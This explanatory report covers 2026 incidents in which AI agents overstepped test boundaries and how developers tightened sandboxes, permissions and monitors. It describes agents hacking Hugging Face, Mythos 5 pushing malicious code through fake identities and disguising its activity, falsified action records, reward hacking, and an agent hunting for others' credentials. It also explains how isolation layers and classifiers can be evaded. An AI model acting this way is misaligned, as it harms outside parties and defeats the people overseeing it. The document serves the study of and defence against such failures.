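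Wijk and colleagues also found that about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of what an agent had done. The examples they saw were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer rather than people. But a monitor relying on those records would have had false information, and the investigators could not rule out that they had missed more sophisticated falsification.

The investigation had significant limits. The investigators agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, which defined the period they could examine and could redact non-public information. They say that nothing important to their conclusions was missing without an explanation. They spent six days at OpenAI's premises, could not query the main model and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging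 Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI confined them to events between 7 and 13 July. The period formally began on 26 June, but almost every transcript they read was from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and the effectiveness of its safeguards.

Outsiders have to rely on OpenAI for evidence of how well its safeguards work. The company found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal system prompt and surrounding software. This measures the effect of the setting and instructions, so we can't attribute the reduction to a content filter. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But it improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident, so they might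 do less well on something unfamiliar.

People had also missed warnings. In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who responded to a related outage in July did not understand the significance. They had the affected service rebuilt, and testing resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own security alert led the company to the agents.

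OpenAI quarantined the main model, delayed some training and began introducing stricter isolation. It now requires reasoning to be monitored in all training and tests where models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, who praised OpenAI's cooperation but argued that safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret".

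Anthropic later tested its own models in a simplified simulation of the attack, using easy exploits so that willingness mattered more than skill. None of its production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to reward-hack did so in 38% of runs. The result is consistent with OpenAI's view that a habit of cheating on tasks was a main cause, though it does not show how OpenAI's model acquired that habit.

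### The UK institute's test

AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve exercises on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had also turned off the developers' cyber classifiers. In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations.

Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the most serious case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to persuade a maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the proposal, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its own four incidents, so those incidents do not cover everything Mythos 5 might do.

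AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. The sandbox had kept the agents out of the institute's other systems, and none had tried to break out of it. Containment worked as designed, but the design allowed the agents to contact strangers. A person's caution prevented harm in the worst case, and AISI says harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

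The institute has since decided that testers must justify internet access each time. It is also adding finer network controls, monitoring during tests, and checks that a task can be solved in the intended way.

### Faulty setups or models that push through boundaries?

The argument that these were failures of setup is strongest for Anthropic's incidents. The company still believes that none would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. For security purposes, the open connection is therefore the first thing to fix, regardless of the models' reasoning. AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone, and some of its prompts wrongly implied that no solution existed within the rules. OpenAI had given agents impossible tasks without a safe way to stop.

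The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that commentators also wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful products. This seems unlikely, because Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI said its models were responsible, and AISI is a government body with no model to sell.

Others think the companies overemphasise the setup. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI wrongly treats the problem as mostly "prosaic", and complains that OpenAI's technical report contains almost none of the agents' reasoning. The second complaint is a little unfair, since OpenAI's accompanying post quotes that reasoning at length and describes the agents as misaligned. But the commentary is right that the lack of better network controls does not explain why hundreds of agents joined an attack they recognised as out of scope.

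The setup clearly affected what the models did. Opus 4.7 stopped when an operator told it that the real site was off limits, and the internal model gave up when it had an approved way to do so. Behaviour also differed between models. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, while the other five models never overstepped in their 44 runs. AISI also found that agents sometimes overstepped even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

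The Claude models already had an open connection, but nothing about it forced them to use it as they did. OpenAI's agents had to create their own opportunity, which is stronger evidence that a model will breach a boundary to finish a task. Neither case required the model to bypass a content filter first.

It is less certain that newer models have improved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared in October alongside a second report from AISI. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being tested. If the newer models behave well only because they suspect a test, their lower rates of harmful behaviour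 may not hold on real systems.

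## Sandboxes and network isolation

If newer models behave better only when they suspect a test, developers cannot rely on that good behaviour to keep the models away from real systems. Isolation works regardless of what a model believes. A program with no route to a website cannot contact it, whether the model that wrote the program thinks the website is real, simulated or off limits. The main difficulty is removing every such route while leaving the model enough to work with.

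### The confinement problem

Computer scientists worked on this long before language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson asked how someone can run a program without letting it pass information to anyone else. For example, a company might run its accounts through a tax program that an outsider wrote. The program has to read the accounts to work, but it should not send them to its author.

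Lampson listed ways such a program could leak information. It might save a copy where its author can read it, send a message, or hide information in something it is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services. *Covert channels*, which nobody designed for communication, are the hardest to stop. One of Lampson's examples was the program's effect on how busy the computer is, which other programs can observe.

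Total isolation would prevent most leaks, since a program that cannot call other programs has few ways to pass information out. But useful programs need other programs, for instance to store files. Lampson therefore proposed that any program a confined program calls must either be trustworthy or be confined too. The same issue arises whenever an agent's sandbox depends on an outside service.

Agents are harder to confine than the tax program because they write new code in the middle of a task, so an auditor can't read all their code before the task starts. Developers also worry about what an agent does to outside systems, not just what it reveals to them. An agent needs an outgoing connection to do either. Reading a web page requires one too, because the computer has to send the page's address, often with search terms, to the website's server. An agent that may "only read" the live web is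 therefore not confined in Lampson's sense.

### Isolation layer by layer

OpenAI runs its sandboxes as virtual computers in the cloud. Containing a model there involves separating the *workload* (the job the computer is running, here an agent's code) from the *host* (the physical server underneath), separating the host from the company's other systems, and leaving no route to the internet.

Two common tools separate running code from its host computer. A *container* limits which files and other programs the code can use, and can restrict it to the one folder a task needs, but it normally shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. A *virtual machine* imitates a whole computer with its own kernel, and software called a hypervisor keeps it apart from the host. OpenAI's design for Linux uses both, according to *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu).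 It puts a restricted container inside a lightweight virtual machine, so code that gets out of the container still does not control the server.

The host also needs limits, because a server in a data centre can usually communicate with many other machines. Firewalls restrict those connections, and identity checks determine which cloud services each machine or person may use. If an agent's code takes over the server, these controls should keep it from reaching the company's other systems.

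The remaining step is to cut off internet access. Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, so administrators list the destinations they permit. This is safer than listing the forbidden ones, because forgetting to permit a destination makes a task fail, which somebody notices, while forgetting to forbid one would leave a way out.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published in August 2026 after the Hugging Face incident, sets a rule for combining these controls. If an agent takes over one workload, or one of the services behind it, that alone should not be enough to get it onto the internet or into the company's other networks without permission.

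Under this rule, every path from the agent's code to the internet should contain at least two barriers that the agent would have to defeat separately. The July arrangement did not meet this standard, because taking over the shared package service was enough to reach the internet.

The rule requires at least two barriers, but it doesn't guarantee containment of an agent that can defeat both. The barriers also have to differ, because two firewalls running the same faulty software share a weakness even though they count as two barriers on the map.

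OpenAI applies the stronger isolation to some software that does not run the model's code. For example, a program that grades a model's work has to open files the model wrote, and a malicious file can exploit a flaw in the program to take control of it. The grading program therefore needs a sandbox even though its developers trust it.

These changes disrupted research. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused any research run in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could restart safely. By 18 August, it required its strictest safeguards for all work involving Astra or specialised hacking models. It moved safety research to the new environments first, and a significant number of the workloads that required these safeguards were still waiting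 to move on that date.

### Training on a stored web

On 23 October 2026 OpenAI announced a further restriction, under which its models would no longer use the live web in training and would instead practise on web pages the company had already collected and indexed. 林 (2026), in *OpenAI以離線網頁訓練前沿模型，限制代理連外*, a Taiwanese news report, writes that the restriction covers all reinforcement learning of frontier models, and that most evaluations also exclude the live internet. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, attributes the decision to the company's assessment of its existing security.

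OpenAI's announcement *Securing our frontier model training environment* stresses that research differs from customers' use of released models. A model in development may not have finished its safety training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* makes the same distinction. It treats sandboxes as the main defence during research and gives more weight to alignment tests, monitoring and protection against misuse once people start using a model.

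Suppose a model in training has to find out when a museum opened. It enters a search, and the index returns a list of stored pages. The model chooses the museum's history page, and the browser in the sandbox loads the saved copy without contacting the museum's server. If OpenAI never saved that page, the request fails and the model has to look elsewhere.

Suppose the model writes a short program that requests the live page at the museum's real address. The container should block the request, because the task does not include access to outside machines. If the container fails, the program is still inside the virtual machine, which can reach the server's network hardware only through the hypervisor.

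If the virtual machine also fails, the program is running on the physical server. The firewall should refuse the connection, since the museum is not among the few destinations the server needs. Identity checks should keep the program out of other internal systems that may have wider access. If the firewall also fails, the request reaches the museum. A monitor may still raise an alarm and let staff stop the job, but only after the first request has been sent.

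The layers can fail in a different order. A gap in the firewall may do no harm, and so go unnoticed, for months while the container and the virtual machine hold. Developers therefore have to test the firewall on its own, assuming that everything inside it has already failed. However, every layer deliberately lets through the connections that the system permits.

虎嗅网 quotes a reader of the forum Hacker News who asked why not just unplug the cable. OpenAI says it still needs outside connections to run its experiments, collect measurements and logs, and verify identities. Some of these connections serve safety, since staff cannot supervise a run without information about it. But each connection is also a permitted path through the barriers, and somebody has to protect it.

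*Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that some security experts think the models best at hacking may need to be tested on *air-gapped* machines, which have no connection to outside networks. This seems practical for a short evaluation on a few computers, with the staff in the same building. It would be much harder for a training run that occupies a large part of a commercial data centre. A developer could, however, air-gap only the most dangerous tests and use ordinary isolation for the rest.

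### What a model misses without the live web

Removing web tasks altogether would be safer still, but customers want agents that can use the web. 程 (2026) points out in *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型* that models need to practise finding information, operating websites and using software, and that without these tasks their training would no longer resemble the work they do later.

Stored pages preserve much of this practice, because the model still has to choose search terms, compare sources that disagree and notice when a page does not answer the question. They also help training by giving every attempt the same pages. On the live web, someone can edit a page and make the grader's reference answer wrong, and the grader will then penalize a model that answers correctly.

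The most obvious loss is current information, since a page saved in September does not contain October's news. The collection also has gaps, so a link that works on the live web may be broken. A more serious problem is that many websites are programs as well as documents. A saved copy of a shop's order page still shows the button, but it does nothing when the model presses it because there is no stock database behind it.

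林 reports that OpenAI's models also practise tasks in web applications, for which plain copies of pages would not be enough. 虎嗅网 compares the offline environment with WebArena, an independent research project that built working imitations of a shop, a discussion forum, a content management system and a code-sharing platform. Researchers can run these sites on their own machines, so a model can buy things, delete posts and make mistakes there without affecting anyone. If the task is to create a code repository, WebArena checks whether a suitable repository exists on the site.

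However, someone has to build and maintain each imitation site, and a few well-made sites are much less varied than the live web, which has broken forms, odd layouts and pages designed to mislead visitors. A model that performs well on the imitations may therefore do worse on real sites. To measure the gap, a developer could train two copies of a small model, one only on imitations and the other with closely supervised access to the live web, and compare them on the same new tasks.

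Offline training might also teach a model to treat what it sees as unreal, since every website it has used is an imitation. Mythos 5 dismissed most of the evidence that it was dealing with real systems as part of a simulation, and that mistake helped it justify an attack. Offline training could encourage the same mistake after release, unless developers also train models to act as though their surroundings may be real. The effect is worth testing for, but it hardly justifies giving an unfinished model access to the live internet.

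### The September pause and the tests that followed

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research agent contacted an outside service through a gap in the network restrictions, and the company paused work on its most capable models until 1 October. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the suspension lasted 11 days. This suspension was separate from the two-week pause in August, which covered reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. According to 林, OpenAI blocked the gap, improved its systems for monitoring and stopping jobs, and completed an assessment before it resumed frontier training and internal use.

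OpenAI also had its own models attack the containment. The red team consisted of GPT-6 Astra Cyber (a version of Astra for security work) and an internal frontier model. OpenAI gave them an isolated copy of its research infrastructure so that a successful attack would not endanger the real one. Their goals included reaching the internet, crossing internal permission boundaries and passing messages between agents meant to be isolated from each other.

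The conditions favoured the attackers, who had the source code, the configuration and documents about possible weaknesses. In some tests they also started with full control of the host, as if an agent had already escaped from its sandbox and evaded the monitors. This let them test the outer network restrictions directly. In an ordinary test, they would reach those restrictions only after all the inner defences had failed.

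The red team found both software flaws and configuration errors. OpenAI's security and infrastructure staff reproduced the problems, fixed them and confirmed that the fixes worked. The company extended its monitoring to cover the kinds of communication the tests revealed. It is continuing the tests. The fixes still depend on human engineers and on its cloud providers.

Readers disagreed about the results. One Hacker News user quoted by 虎嗅网 complained that OpenAI had handed over all the tools and then pretended to be surprised. Another thought that a test of a defence should give the attacker every advantage. The second user is right if the aim is to find faults. A capable agent may learn the configuration itself during a long run, and a repair made after such a test also protects against an attacker who knows less.

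The complaint is fairer when people treat success in these tests as the chance of an escape in ordinary training. Two probabilities are involved:

P(reaches the internet) = P(controls the host) × P(reaches the internet | controls the host).

A test that starts from full control measures only the last term. With invented numbers, suppose that attackers who control the host reach the internet half the time, but an agent in training gains that control in only one run in 10,000. The chance of an escape by this path is then one in 20,000 per run. Repairing the network restrictions lowers the 50%, and better sandboxes lower the one in 10,000. (An agent that finds a permitted connection into the outside world may not need to control the host at all, so this sum does not cover every way out.)

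According to 虎嗅网, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, argues that AI companies may exaggerate the dangers of their own models, but that underestimating those dangers could be worse. The tests at least reflect badly on OpenAI's own earlier work, since they exposed faults in an environment that the company had spent the summer strengthening.

### How Anthropic and the UK institute tightened their tests

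Anthropic concluded in August that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now runs its high-risk hacking tests under stronger isolation. It also tests whether unreleased models can break out of its virtual machines, so that staff can find and fix the weaknesses.

The company then ran automated monitors over transcripts of its recent internal evaluations. In the runs that used its own sandbox tools, it found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox to reach outside resources. It did find that models had used various configuration errors, but without compromising any outside system. Among the cases the monitors could detect, configuration errors were therefore more common than escapes that needed a new flaw.

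Anthropic now asks any organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow similar practices. By default, the sandbox should have no internet access and should connect only to the interface used to reach the model. Testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model examine the configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. If it gets out, it should stop and report how.

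Anthropic recommends doing this at length because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs. A model that escaped in 3% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of never escaping in 100 test runs (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So 100 runs without an escape rule out only escape rates above roughly 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, 1,000 runs would produce about 30 escapes. Testers would need about 3,000 clean runs to lower the limit to 0.1%, and even then one escape in 1,000 runs would not be surprising.

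The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used a message board to share what they had learned, so one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others. To rely on such figures, testers have to keep the runs separate or test a whole group of agents together.

Anthropic also tells its partners to state the permitted targets in the prompt, as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than a claim about the environment that may turn out to be false. This addresses the confusion in its own incidents. But *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance published in November 2026, warns organisations not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It is aimed at tests in which an agent has tools, credentials or network access, or runs with reduced safeguards, where a model's own restraint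 is the least certain protection.

In August, Anthropic still expected some evaluations to need the internet, but by October it had become stricter. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, ran commands on a server, reached data behind an access restriction, or bypassed the limits of its own page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It found minimal real-world impact and considers the behaviour much less severe than the intrusions it had reported in July and September.

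Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. The cut will last until Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026).

Giving an agent a stored copy of the web is a drastic response to cases that did little harm, but it fits the kind of failure. An agent that is allowed to browse can submit the wrong form even when its sandbox works as designed, and a stored copy puts the real form out of reach. However, some of the cases came from everyday internal use, where this restriction would be a greater drawback because staff often need an agent that can work with current information and real accounts.

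The UK's AI Security Institute faced a different trade-off. It had given its agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker. Restricting access makes a test safer, but it may also make a model look less dangerous than it would be in the hands of an attacker without those limits. After its incident, the institute paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the changes the institute promised in August are now in place, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and that it can resume most of its evaluation work.

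### Where isolation can still fail

Misconfiguration has so far been one of the most common causes of containment failure. On 29 July, Irregular, the partner that built the exercises in Anthropic's incidents, told OpenAI about a similar case involving OpenAI's models. The models again had internet access by mistake, and they exploited a real website whose address happened to match that of the fictional target. OpenAI says the models did not need a sophisticated escape or an unknown software flaw.

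A model needs little skill to use a connection left open by mistake, and the mistake affects every run of the environment until someone corrects it. It helps to run a small program inside the sandbox before each run to confirm that it can't contact an outside machine. But the program tests only the routes its author thought of, and the gap that led to the September pause was in restrictions that OpenAI had just spent weeks strengthening.

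A service shared by many sandboxes creates a different weakness, because it is connected to all of them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both removed some of these services. A developer can also replace a live service with stored content, as OpenAI did with the web, and give each sandbox a fixed collection of the software packages it needs. The collection will go out of date, and some tasks will fail because a package is missing. Services for logging and identity checks are harder to replace, because they exist to connect the sandboxes with the people who supervise them. Under Lampson's rule, a developer still has to be able to trust any such service that it cannot confine.

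The kernels and hypervisors that isolate an agent are large programs, and researchers regularly find vulnerabilities in them. A hypervisor with an unknown flaw passes the same routine tests as one without it, so a clean record offers little reassurance. Putting a container inside a virtual machine helps because an agent normally needs a separate flaw in each to escape. Fixing flaws quickly also helps, but only with those the defenders know about.

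All of these weaknesses become more serious as models get better at security work. The sandboxes that held earlier models at OpenAI may have had flaws that went unnoticed because those models usually stopped when they reached the limits. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that AI progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that risks now appear earlier, during development. Developers therefore have to keep testing whether a model can escape as it improves during training, rather than wait until it is ready for release.

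Defenders have some advantages, since they can read all the source code, attack a copy before an agent attacks the original, and repair the flaws they find. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models, which would let defences improve as attacks do. For this to work, the developer has to use enough computing power to find a flaw before an agent in training does.

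The test also depends on the attacking model reporting what it finds. A model that treats safeguards as obstacles might not report a flaw it could use, and a report of no flaws would then be very little evidence that there are none. Developers can check for this by planting known flaws in the copy and counting how many the model reports. They can also use several models, as OpenAI did, although models with similar training might omit the same flaws.

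## Permissions, credentials and who may use an unfiltered model

Even a well-isolated agent usually needs access to something outside its sandbox, such as a repository where it can submit code. *Access control* determines which files, accounts and network addresses an agent may use, and what it may do with them. It also determines which people may use a model whose filters the developer has reduced or removed.

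### Least privilege

The guiding principle is *least privilege*, which means giving a program or person only the access that the current task requires. An agent proves its identity with a *credential*, such as a password or an access key. Many programs hold standing credentials, which work until somebody cancels them. NHI Mgmt Group, which advises on the identities of software and machines, recommends issuing access only for the task at hand and giving each agent an identity separate from its user's. The separate identity lets administrators see in the logs which actions were the agent's and cut off its access without locking out the user. If a key expires after an hour, a copy found in a log file a week later won't work, but expiry offers less protection against the agent itself, which can do a lot in that hour.

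AI companies have applied the same principle to their own systems this year. Anthropic reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data. OpenAI also reduced standing privileges in its research environment.

### One bug, two sets of permissions

Suppose an online shop charges some customers the wrong tax, and an engineer asks a coding agent to fix the bug. The agent has to read and change the shop's source code, run tests, download a few software packages and submit the fix for review. It does not need real customer records, because invented orders will reproduce the bug.

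| Resource | Narrow permissions | Broad permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Files | A working copy of the shop's source code | The engineer's whole computer, including saved passwords |
| Database | A test copy with invented orders | Live customer records, which the agent can change |
| Code repository | One new branch, with a key that expires after an hour | Every project, with a permanent key |
| Network | The repository and a store of approved packages | Any address |
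| Release | The engineer reviews and releases the repair | The agent can release it |

Now suppose the bug report contains planted instructions to send the customer list to an outside address, an attack called *prompt injection*. If the filter misses them and the model complies, narrow permissions still prevent the leak that broad permissions would allow, because the agent can't read the list or send anything to the address.

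Even with these narrow permissions, the agent could do some harm. It could put a flaw into the repair, which an inattentive engineer might release. It could also wreck its working copy, though replacing that would take only a few minutes.

The agent may cause harm without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal log of cases where Claude did more than its user wanted. In one, it misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of code. In another, it tried to restructure a live database. A filter for malicious hacking would detect little in these cases, but an account without access to the live database would have blocked the second.

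### What narrow permissions cost

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how much useful work agents lose under such limits. They gave 12 models the same 89 programming tasks, three times each, under three policies. Under the loosest policy, the agent had full administrator rights. Under the second, it worked as an ordinary user. The strictest policy kept it as an ordinary user and also limited its network access, files and privileges.

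Under the strictest policy, every model's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. That policy made seven of the tasks impossible, which can explain at most about eight points of any model's drop.

For two models, the drop in success came mostly from losing administrator rights, and the other limits had little further effect. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell from 71.9% to 56.6% without administrator rights, then to 53.9% when the other limits were added. Grok 4.5's fell from 82% to 73%, then rose to 74.9%, although the other limits raised its cost for the full set of tasks from about $82 to $123.

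Nobody told the agents about the limits, so they learned of them only when a command failed. When the limits caused additional failures, the agents mostly ran out of time or submitted wrong answers instead of stopping early. Telling agents about the limits in advance might prevent some of this wasted effort.

### Asking a person first

A developer may not want to decide in advance which risky actions to allow. Claude Code originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are harmless, so this rate alone does not show that users are careless.

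Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous request by having 1,053 paid testers work on a coding project. In each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time. They rejected about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. *Auto mode*, in which a classifier makes these decisions, blocked 89% of the same commands.

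The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so engineers protecting a live system might be more careful. Anthropic was also testing its own product. Still, the gap is too large to dismiss, and we would expect the decline over a session if people grew tired of clicking "approve".

Adding human review to auto mode would have helped very little in this experiment. Auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's. Both checks together would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, barely more than auto mode alone.

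### How auto mode decides

Anthropic began making auto mode the default on several paid plans in August 2026. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

In the tax example, the agent can read the source code without a check, because reading changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project, because the engineer can review and undo those edits. Most other actions, such as running shell commands or contacting websites, go to the classifier unless the user has already allowed them with a narrow rule. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run any code.

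The classifier works in two stages. A fast model first gives a yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the classifier runs a second stage that reasons before deciding. This stage checks the action against more than 20 block rules and a few exceptions, then checks whether the user authorised it. Anthropic's default is to trust only the working directory and the repositories already linked to the project, so a company has to add any other systems it wants trusted.

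The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results from its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the tool results because they may contain planted instructions. But this means that if the agent proposes cancelling a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot check whether the agent found the right job or guessed.

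When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to take over. If no user is present, the program stops.

Auto mode is a classifier, so like a content filter, it sometimes blocks what is harmless and misses what is dangerous. In Anthropic's original tests, the first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. But the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. That 17% is only about nine cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

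In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed code has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier and reports that its miss rate on attacks designed by Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%. It has also added "hard denies", which are actions the classifier should refuse even if the user asks for them, such as sending secrets to an outside service. This should prevent mistakes about whether the user consented, but the classifier still has to detect that an action would send secrets out.

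Auto mode can wrongly allow an action, as it would have for most of the internal research model's attack in the 2026 incidents. The account's permissions then determine what the action can do. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Vetted users

CyberScoop reports that Claude Opus 4.8, given a general description, could reproduce nearly 80% of known flaws in real open-source software without safeguards, but only 1% with them. Security teams need these abilities to find flaws before attackers do, so developers give some of them access to models with fewer filters.

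Anthropic's main programme of this kind is Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in June the company added about 150 organisations to the original group of about 50. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. By the time of the expansion, the original partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

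*Project Glasswing*, an online summary of the model's system card, says that classifiers still monitored how partners used Mythos Preview but did not block their requests. Anthropic can also remove filters for only one subject. SecurityBrief Asia reports that the company planned to give a few biology researchers a version of Mythos 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards. This applies the principle of least privilege to people, since a biologist doesn't need help with hacking.

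OpenAI planned to give access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders through Daybreak Blue. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI declined to name the organisations, so outsiders can't easily judge how well it chose them.

Vetting can keep out people with bad intentions, but an attacker may steal a trusted partner's credentials. This risk grows with the number of partners. If each had a 1% chance per year of losing control of an account (an invented figure), the chance of at least one loss that year would be about 39% with 50 partners and 87% with 200. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will eventually need the most advanced cyber tools. It could hardly vet them all as closely as its first partners, so it says wider access will require much stronger safeguards against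 misuse.

Vetting the user does not make the model behave well. The UK's AI Security Institute had no malicious purpose, but Mythos 5 still attacked real people and organisations during the institute's test.

### What Anthropic requires of evaluation partners

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. It published them on 31 August 2026 and says it follows them internally as well. Besides isolating the sandbox, testing whether the model can escape from it and stating the limits of the exercise in every prompt, partners should:

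- keep the access keys for the model's interface outside the sandbox, where the model cannot copy them
- confirm that each task has a solution, because agents often look for another way when a target is offline or a task is impossible
- monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity throughout, and end the exercise and alert a person if the model goes outside its scope.

These requirements address several causes of the incidents. A working sandbox would have prevented the intrusions that began in a partner's misconfigured exercises, and checking that tasks had a solution would have removed one reason for OpenAI's agents to look for one elsewhere. But the requirements help only if partners carry them out properly.

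The practices do not apply to customers who use models with safeguards on, such as Fable 5. They also did not yet cover partners who use Mythos 5 for purposes other than evaluation, although that model also runs without cyber safeguards. Anthropic said in August that it was developing similar practices for those partners.

Restricting access to an unfiltered model limits where it can cause harm, but it also leaves fewer outsiders able to check the developer's claims about it. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the UK institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release.

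### The warning about internal use

A company's own staff often have the earliest access to a model, before it has all its safeguards. Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, reports a warning about this from Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI. At a briefing on 29 September, Chan said models inside AI companies have not necessarily gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought running models with cyber safeguards off may have contributed to some recent incidents, but did not name any.

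Chan also suggested that the evaluations companies publish before a release may not represent how the companies have used the model. For instance, a test of the public version with its filters on would give little information about the risk from an unfiltered version that staff had been running for months.

Gioino writes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged the gap. But the cited statements are earlier ones about hacking tests, where developers have a good reason to remove filters. They do not cover the broader concern about everyday work by staff.

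Some of the companies' other measures do address it. In August, Anthropic said it had extended its monitoring to most internal use of frontier agents and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Such controls might also catch mistakes like the "internal use" flag that switched off the filters for its contractors. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. According to its safety overview, OpenAI also required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. Chan's warning therefore seems to describe the period before these changes better than the companies' current policies, though outsiders cannot easily check how consistently the companies apply those policies.

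### Where access control depends on the model's good conduct

An engineer can instruct an agent not to touch the live database or give the agent an account that cannot reach it. Only the instruction depends on the model's cooperation. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, studied how often developers could replace such instructions with enforced limits. Yan found 870 security rules in 481 public files of standing instructions for Claude Code. Only 4% to 16% of the rules matched a built-in control, depending on how exact the match had to be.

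Claude Code can enforce a ban on a particular command by rejecting it. It has no built-in control for a rule like "never put customer secrets in logs", because enforcing it requires judging what counts as a secret. Developers can write additional checks for some of these rules, so the share they could enforce is higher than 16%. But both kinds of rule look the same in the file, and a developer gets no sign of which ones the software will enforce.

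Written rules are still useful. Yan cites earlier research in which removing one sentence about an agent's permitted scope raised its rate of out-of-scope actions from zero to 17.1%. Some models also comply with refusals more reliably than others. In a test that began just after an automatic reviewer had rejected an action, OpenAI found that Astra never tried to get around the decision. These results are encouraging, but they do not guarantee that a model will behave the same way in another setting.

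Enforced permissions can also depend on an agent's behavior if it can find someone else's credentials. One agent in Anthropic's internal log hit a login error and began searching for other access keys. The limits on its own account would not have applied to a key from a more powerful account. A well-behaved agent would have stopped and asked, but keeping such keys out of its reach is safer.

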